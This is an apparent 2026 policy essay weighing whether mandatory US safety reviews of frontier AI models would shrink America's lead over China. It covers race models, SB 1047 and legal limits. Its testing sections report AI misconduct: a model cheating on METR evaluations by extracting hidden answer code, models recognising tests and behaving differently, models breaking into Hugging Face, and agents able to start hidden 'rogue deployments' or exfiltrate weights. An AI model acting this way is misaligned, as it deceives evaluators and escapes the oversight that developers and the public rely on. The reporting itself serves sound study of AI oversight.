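| Estimate of the lead | Days | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out (Raschka) | 64 | 47% | 141% |
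| The same model on December 3 (Raschka) | 93 | 32% | 97% |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 122 | 25% | 74% |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | about 183 to 213 | 14–16% | 42–49% |
| General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | about 243 | 12% | 37% |

A 90-day review would use up nearly all of the US lead by Raschka's December figure, but less than half of it by the hacking figures, which are the relevant ones for the review Trump ordered. A 30-day review would use up about a seventh of the lead by the hacking figures.

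These percentages describe a single release. What happens over several releases depends on whether the company has to stop work during each review.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 91 days, or four a year, and each model goes through a review of *r* days. If the company works on the next model during the review, every model comes out *r* days late. With 30-day reviews, the first and fourth models are each 30 days late, and the pace of releases doesn't change. If the company can't start a model until officials have cleared the last one, the delays add up, and model number *n* comes out *n* × *r* days late. Four 30-day reviews would then delay the fourth model by 120 days, which is longer than the entire US lead on Raschka's estimate. Four 90-day reviews would delay it by 360 days, and the company would release about two models a year instead of four.

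Laboratories work much more like the first case. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 at the start of September, Opus 5.5 later that month and Fable 5.2 by the second week of November, so it almost certainly began some of these models before releasing the previous ones. It also withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April and still had two new models ready nine weeks later. Companies already accept some delay between finishing a model and selling it widely. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30 and released it to the public on October 13.

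Work on the next model can continue during a review, but more slowly, because some engineers have to answer officials' questions and the company learns some things from users later. If each 30-day review delayed the next model by even five days, four reviews a year would add 20 days of delay a year to the initial 30.

A rule could also delay a company's own work on a model. *Certified Safe* would require permission before a large training run, and the draft SAFE AI Act would have the government test models before their own developers could use them. As AI does more of the research, a company that can't use its newest model internally is slower to build the next one. A 30-day review before internal use could therefore reduce the US lead much more than a 30-day review before public release.

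### Sales, military use and copying

A company that releases every model 30 days late can still sell each one for as long as before, and it can sell the old model in the meantime. It loses the extra revenue from one month of having a better product, and some of its lead over rivals who aren't under review. That lead could matter now that the alternatives are good. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, and that Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi above every closed model except Opus 5.5 when Kimi came out.

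Lost sales could eventually slow research too. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for further investment. On that view, a review that drove many customers away from American companies would do more harm than the delay itself. A month is probably too short to drive many away, but an unpredictable wait might.

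A review before public release need not delay military use, because the government gets the model before the public does. The argument about military competition with China is therefore a weak objection to this kind of review. It is a stronger objection to limits on training, which would delay the model for everyone, including the Pentagon.

Delay can even help defenders. Fasano and colleagues credit the restricted release of Mythos Preview with giving defenders about five months before attackers had a similar model. AISI likewise describes the gap between open and closed models as time to prepare. Once that time runs out, attacks become cheap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

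Tom Uren doubted in June that holding models back could achieve much (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). He was right that the ability would spread, but a restricted release is meant to gain some months before it does, and those months can still be useful.

Releasing a model later may also slow rivals who copy it through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. How much a delay would reduce the American lead depends on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation, which was also at issue in the dispute over DeepSeek-R1.

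The evidence that Chinese developers depend on distilling American models is mixed. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at exploiting software flaws. Chinese developers also went quiet for two months after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), the Chinese commentator She Zongming treats it as the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models are all copies. The release suggests that Chinese developers can make progress with less distillation, though one good model doesn't rule out earlier copying. If so, a US review would shorten the American lead by at least part of the time the review took.

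### What else sets the lead

Computing power very likely affects the US lead more than a month of testing would. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. They also report that the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. At that pace, the sevenfold difference between the two countries equals roughly two years of growth.

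Chinese models are far less than two years behind, so more chips don't translate directly into better models. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts think Chinese companies have compensated with more efficient methods, perhaps with some loss of performance. A chip's location is also an imperfect guide to who uses it, since a company can rent machines abroad.

The shortage does make it harder for Chinese companies to serve customers. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights was one way around the problem, because it let other companies run the model on their own machines.

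Trade data suggest that traders smuggled $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The smuggling shows that buyers can evade the export controls, but also that they can't easily get the chips they want legally. A government worried about losing 30 days to a safety review could try to make up the time by enforcing the controls it already has, although nobody has produced a reliable estimate of how many days of lead a given number of chips is worth.

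### Why a close race may lower safety

*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013, is the best-known theoretical account of the problem. It models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

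A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 that victory is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the rival can overtake it by choosing a level slightly below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The rival holds back only if letting the leader win is worth at least as much, which requires *s* to be no more than Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, that level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

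Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more information makes a race more dangerous, because a team that knows how close its rival is has more reason to cut corners. By that reasoning, better public estimates of the gap with China could do some harm as well as good.

The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. If the lead stays at 0.3 and enmity at 1, and a law forces only the leader to adopt a safety level of 0.5, the rival can win with a level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to just over 80%. This is the competitiveness argument in its simplest form. If the same minimum binds both teams, the rival can't go below 0.5, so the leader can adopt a level of almost 0.8 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20%.

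Whether an American review resembles the first law or the second depends on how much it reduces *c* − *s*. Tests that run while the company works on its next model reduce it only a little, and then even a rule that binds one side does no great harm. In the model, the race also has a single finish line, after which nobody can catch up. Since 2025, the competition between Chinese and American companies has been more like a series of short races, in which falling behind in one has not kept anyone out of the next. That could change if AI soon speeds up its own development, as Amodei worries it will.

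### The dispute over calling it a race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential case for the race framing in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligent AI to bring a decisive military advantage and argued that the United States had to get there first. But he also wanted the US to have a comfortable lead so that it could give up some of it for safety if necessary. This fits the formula above, where a larger Δ allows a larger *s*. Someone who believes in the race can therefore still accept a review if the lead is long enough.

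Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race is under way, because it can make cooperation harder and encourage developers to neglect safety. In the model, such talk raises *e*. Defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, but he feared that belief in one would lead armed forces to cut corners on testing.

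Scharre was writing about weapons, and the point about spending looks dated now that companies spend so much on general-purpose models. The warning about testing is less dated. In May 2026, Trump called off a voluntary review because of the lead over China, without any published estimate of how much the review would reduce that lead.

The main weakness in the critics' case is that the competition is real, whatever anyone calls it. Chinese and American companies are a few months apart and sell to the same customers. It is much less certain that China would exploit any American caution. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) says both governments have expressed concern about the risks, and Z.ai delayed releasing its weights in a month when it had strong commercial reasons to publish them. Neither the stated concern nor the delay is a commitment that Washington could rely on.

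A minimum standard for both countries would ordinarily require a treaty, or at least parallel laws. Congress could impose part of that standard on its own by applying the same tests to any model that a company offers in the United States, as Hawley and Blumenthal proposed. That would cover Moonshot's sales to American businesses, but not its training runs in Beijing or the weights that anyone can download.

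## Doubts about testing, legal authority and motive

Any minimum standard for frontier models depends on tests that distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. If no such tests exist, officials might reject pre-approval for that reason rather than because of China. They might also believe the president lacks the legal power to require it, or have motives unrelated to China's AI industry.

### Why a test at release may come too late

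METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not enough. Crash tests work for cars because cars mainly endanger the people who use them, but a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. If the company has already used the model for months, a test in the week before release comes too late to prevent these harms.

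METR wanted companies to test models before using them widely in-house, and to improve security and monitoring. It still thought testing before release was probably necessary, because it can prevent harm by outside users.

Events in 2026 supported METR's argument. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR now thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessments of one model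 at its release.

METR's reasoning is an argument against relying on a check at release, but not against government approval in general. The scheme in *Certified Safe* would begin before training, and the draft SAFE AI Act would have the government test models before their developers used them. METR's reasoning probably supports a rule stricter than ordinary pre-approval, although such a rule would also slow American companies more.

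### What testers could measure in 2026

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release and tried to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Sol cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

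| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

A regulator with a 100-hour limit could have approved or refused Sol, depending on the scoring rule. METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far beyond existing models.

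METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was open, because a company that notices crude misconduct would probably notice worse. It would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that telling a safer model from a more deceptive one requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional testing before release does not provide.

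The second International AI Safety Report found that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and concluded that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness of being tested they measure. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that reducing overall awareness is not a reliable goal, because a model can understand a test in several ways, with different effects on its behaviour.

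Some other limits are easier to fix. Testers told Axios that they sometimes had days instead of weeks, and that they shared one connection with capped use. One evaluator, Chris Canal, was asked to build a harder hacking test from unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced many of the difficulties to the voluntary system, because testers depend on companies for access and "have to stay on their good side". A law could give testers more time and better access, so these weaknesses are a reason for compulsory testing.

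Written safety arguments had problems too. METR (2026) reviewed the part of a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report had established it. METR was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of reports that the model had automated any key field. A strict regulator reading only Anthropic's report might have refused to approve a model that was safe in this respect.

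### Who gave this as a reason against approval

The record of doubts about testing is thin. The clearest example comes from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, who opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024. She wrote in a letter that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers had no standardised tests for confirming that a system could cause the harms the bill described (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). A week later, eight Democratic members of Congress from California made a similar point to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to Roll Call (2024). Two technology trade groups, SIIA and CTA (2024), objected that the bill assumed developers could assure the safety of their models when no standards existed for measuring the risks.

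Each of them also raised other objections. Lofgren questioned whether advanced models could cause mass casualties and warned about American competitiveness. In another letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and ended by warning that the US lead over China was "by no means guaranteed". SIIA and CTA warned that the bill would push users towards less safe foreign models.

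Trump, Vance, Sacks and Lutnick do not appear to have publicly cited weak tests as a reason against approval. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan came closest when it acknowledged that frontier models are poorly understood, but it responded with plans for better evaluations. The four men may have kept any doubts private, since a politician who wants Americans to adopt AI has little to gain from telling them that nobody can show it is safe.

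### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was the most prominent American bill over which doubts about safety testing were publicly debated, though it did not require pre-approval. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some large modifications of those models.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical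 infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

The developer would have made that judgement itself. It would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The attorney general could have sued over violations, and if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the thresholds, but not individual models.

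Lofgren was wrong that the bill required companies to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. Developers only had to "consider" it, and the bill's supporters pointed out in *Setting the Record Straight* that the government had published some guidance that July. The broader complaint about testing was fairer, because a company with poor tests would have struggled to know whether a risk was unreasonable. But the bill asked for reasonable care, a much lower standard than proof of safety.

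### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's design. He warned that covering only the largest models could create a "false sense of security", an argument that would support a broader law.

He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". This objection is reasonable for a law about discrimination or privacy but weaker for SB 1047, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so in an ordinary conversation. NetChoice's coalition letter, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), had made the related objection that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

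Another objection to the design was that rules must keep pace with the technology. The bill partly addressed this by requiring a state agency to update the computing thresholds every year.

Newsom's objection about evidence came closest to questioning whether tests of a finished model are reliable, but he did not argue that they are unreliable. He wanted better evidence about where AI was heading and which risks to regulate, with rules based on science and an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not treat the lack of evidence as a reason to do nothing, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

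Newsom wrote little about competition in the message. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about curtailing innovation, but he did not mention China. He had been more direct earlier that month, when he told a conference hosted by Salesforce that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to CBS News. He seems to have been more concerned about California's economy than about the national lead.

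The blogger thezvi did not believe that Newsom thought SB 1047 insufficiently comprehensive when he vetoed it, and pointed to heavy lobbying. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Fortune (2024) notes that Fei-Fei Li, who led the researchers Newsom then asked for advice, had vocally opposed the bill and had an AI start-up that had raised $230 million. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on the same largest models that he had criticised SB 1047 for singling out, so his complaint about size seems not to have been decisive.

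### Weak tests as a reason for caution

Supporters of approval can accept nearly everything METR found and still reach the opposite conclusion from Lofgren's. Even if nobody can tell whether a model is safe, someone has to decide whether to release it, and without an approval rule the developer, who profits from the release, makes that decision. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that frontier models should be released only when the government can assure the public that they are safe. METR was more cautious in its comment on the Action Plan, asking the government to prepare for required reporting and outside oversight in case circumstances called for them.

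Demanding proof might keep every model off the market, as Anthropic warned in June 2026, so a workable rule would need a lower standard. A regulator could refuse models that clearly fail and attach conditions to the rest, such as limiting the first release to a small group of customers and requiring that use be monitored. OpenAI and the government improvised a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6. Such conditions don't work for open-weight models.

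I find the case for caution stronger than the case for leaving the decision to developers, at least for models with abilities like Mythos's. But how long a regulator should wait for better evidence depends on how much harm the delay would do, so fear of falling behind China strengthens the case against caution.

### Whether a president could require approval

Mark and Scher argue that a general approval rule would probably need a new law, mainly because of the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal, because Congress had not clearly given the EPA that power. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the court also told judges to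 stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

The Defense Production Act is unlikely to be enough to support a ban on unapproved releases. It lets the president collect information and put defence orders first, powers that suited Biden's reporting requirement much better. CAISI has no regulatory power of its own. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) concludes that Trump could not lawfully have made the review in Executive Order 14409 compulsory without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would have blocked an attempt.

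Ten days after that order, Lutnick used an existing statute to impose export controls on Anthropic's models. But export law governs foreigners' access. A company that could reliably check nationality might have kept serving Americans, so those controls are a poor legal basis for a general licence.

Legal limits explain why the June order was voluntary better than they explain why there is no licensing law. If the White House had been held back only by a lack of authority, it would have asked Congress for more, but in March 2026 it advised Congress not to create an AI regulator.

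The time it takes to make federal rules can also strengthen the competitiveness argument. Mark and Scher write that an important new rule ordinarily goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, public comment for 30 to 60 days and a final review of up to 90 more. These steps could take about seven or eight months, not counting drafting, and the tests in the rule might be outdated by the end. Congress could exempt an AI agency from parts of this process.

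### The First Amendment

Even if Congress passed an approval law, free-speech protections could limit it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program, courts treated human-readable source code as speech. Mark and Scher think training algorithms are therefore probably protected, but weights probably aren't, because they are instructions to a machine and nobody reads them to learn another person's ideas. The Supreme Court has not settled either question.

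If courts treated releasing a model as speech, a licence requirement would be a prior restraint, a limit imposed before anyone speaks. The government would then generally need clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and would have to justify each refusal. That last condition conflicts with a safety case, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, and whoever has that burden will often lose when tests are weak.

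Courts might not apply these conditions if the law targeted what models do rather than the ideas they express. A test of whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon is harder to classify, because the instructions are text. If courts treated the test as a limit on speech, the government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly written rule. Mark and Scher expect it could, because the Supreme Court has accepted limits on speech to prevent terrorism. They favour approval rules, so they have some reason to be optimistic, but they also advise lawmakers to assume courts will protect AI strongly.

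Trump's complaint about censorship was political and much broader. It differs from the competitiveness argument because a narrow test for hacking or weapons should satisfy someone worried about censorship, but not someone who thinks any delay helps China. Trump's acceptance of the cyber review in June 2026 fits a worry about censorship, though he also insisted on shortening the review. Both concerns underlie the fear that censored Chinese models will spread if American ones are held back.

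### Incumbents, disbelief and money

Vance said in Paris that he suspected large companies ask for safety rules to keep out competitors. Lofgren and Eshoo made the same objection to SB 1047, and added that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulator. Just Security raised a similar concern about large developers' role in choosing "trusted partners" under the June 2026 order.

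People who mainly fear incumbents should object to that arrangement too, and should be more willing to accept a rule that exempts small firms. Those who mainly fear China have a reason to protect the incumbents, because they hold most of the American lead. The two fears justify the same policy only if start-ups or open-source developers are important to that lead, as Lofgren and Eshoo believed. Distrust of large technology companies can also lead people to favour regulation, and it helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

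Disbelief in catastrophe is easier to confuse with fear of China. Suppose a review lowers the chance of a disaster by *p*, the disaster would cost *D*, and the delay costs *C*. The review is worthwhile if *pD* is greater than *C*. A sceptic rejects it because *p* seems close to zero, and someone worried about the race because *C* seems large. Each belief makes the other more persuasive, since even a small cost is greater than a benefit of zero.

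New evidence of danger should change the mind of someone who doubts the danger, even if China is as close as before. Bessent and other officials roughly fit this pattern. They began to support a review after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so doubt about the danger had probably mattered more to them in 2025 than they said. Lofgren wrote in 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, and supported action against "demonstrable" risks. The Commerce Department also used the word "demonstrable" when it gave CAISI its list of risks.

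The evidence that industry money was a cause is mostly circumstantial. Government Technology observed that House members who opposed SB 1047 appeared to echo the arguments of large technology companies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter in its own appeal to Newsom. This shows that politicians and companies used the same arguments, but not that the companies paid for them. Lofgren could also draw on years of work on AI legislation.

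Lobbying should matter most where companies' interests conflict with preserving the US lead over China. The two aligned on the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and the companies still lost. In May 2026, industry pressure affected the timing and terms of the cyber review but did not prevent it. Companies could publicly cite the race with China to oppose rules that would also have cost them money, so their sincerity is hard to judge from their arguments alone.
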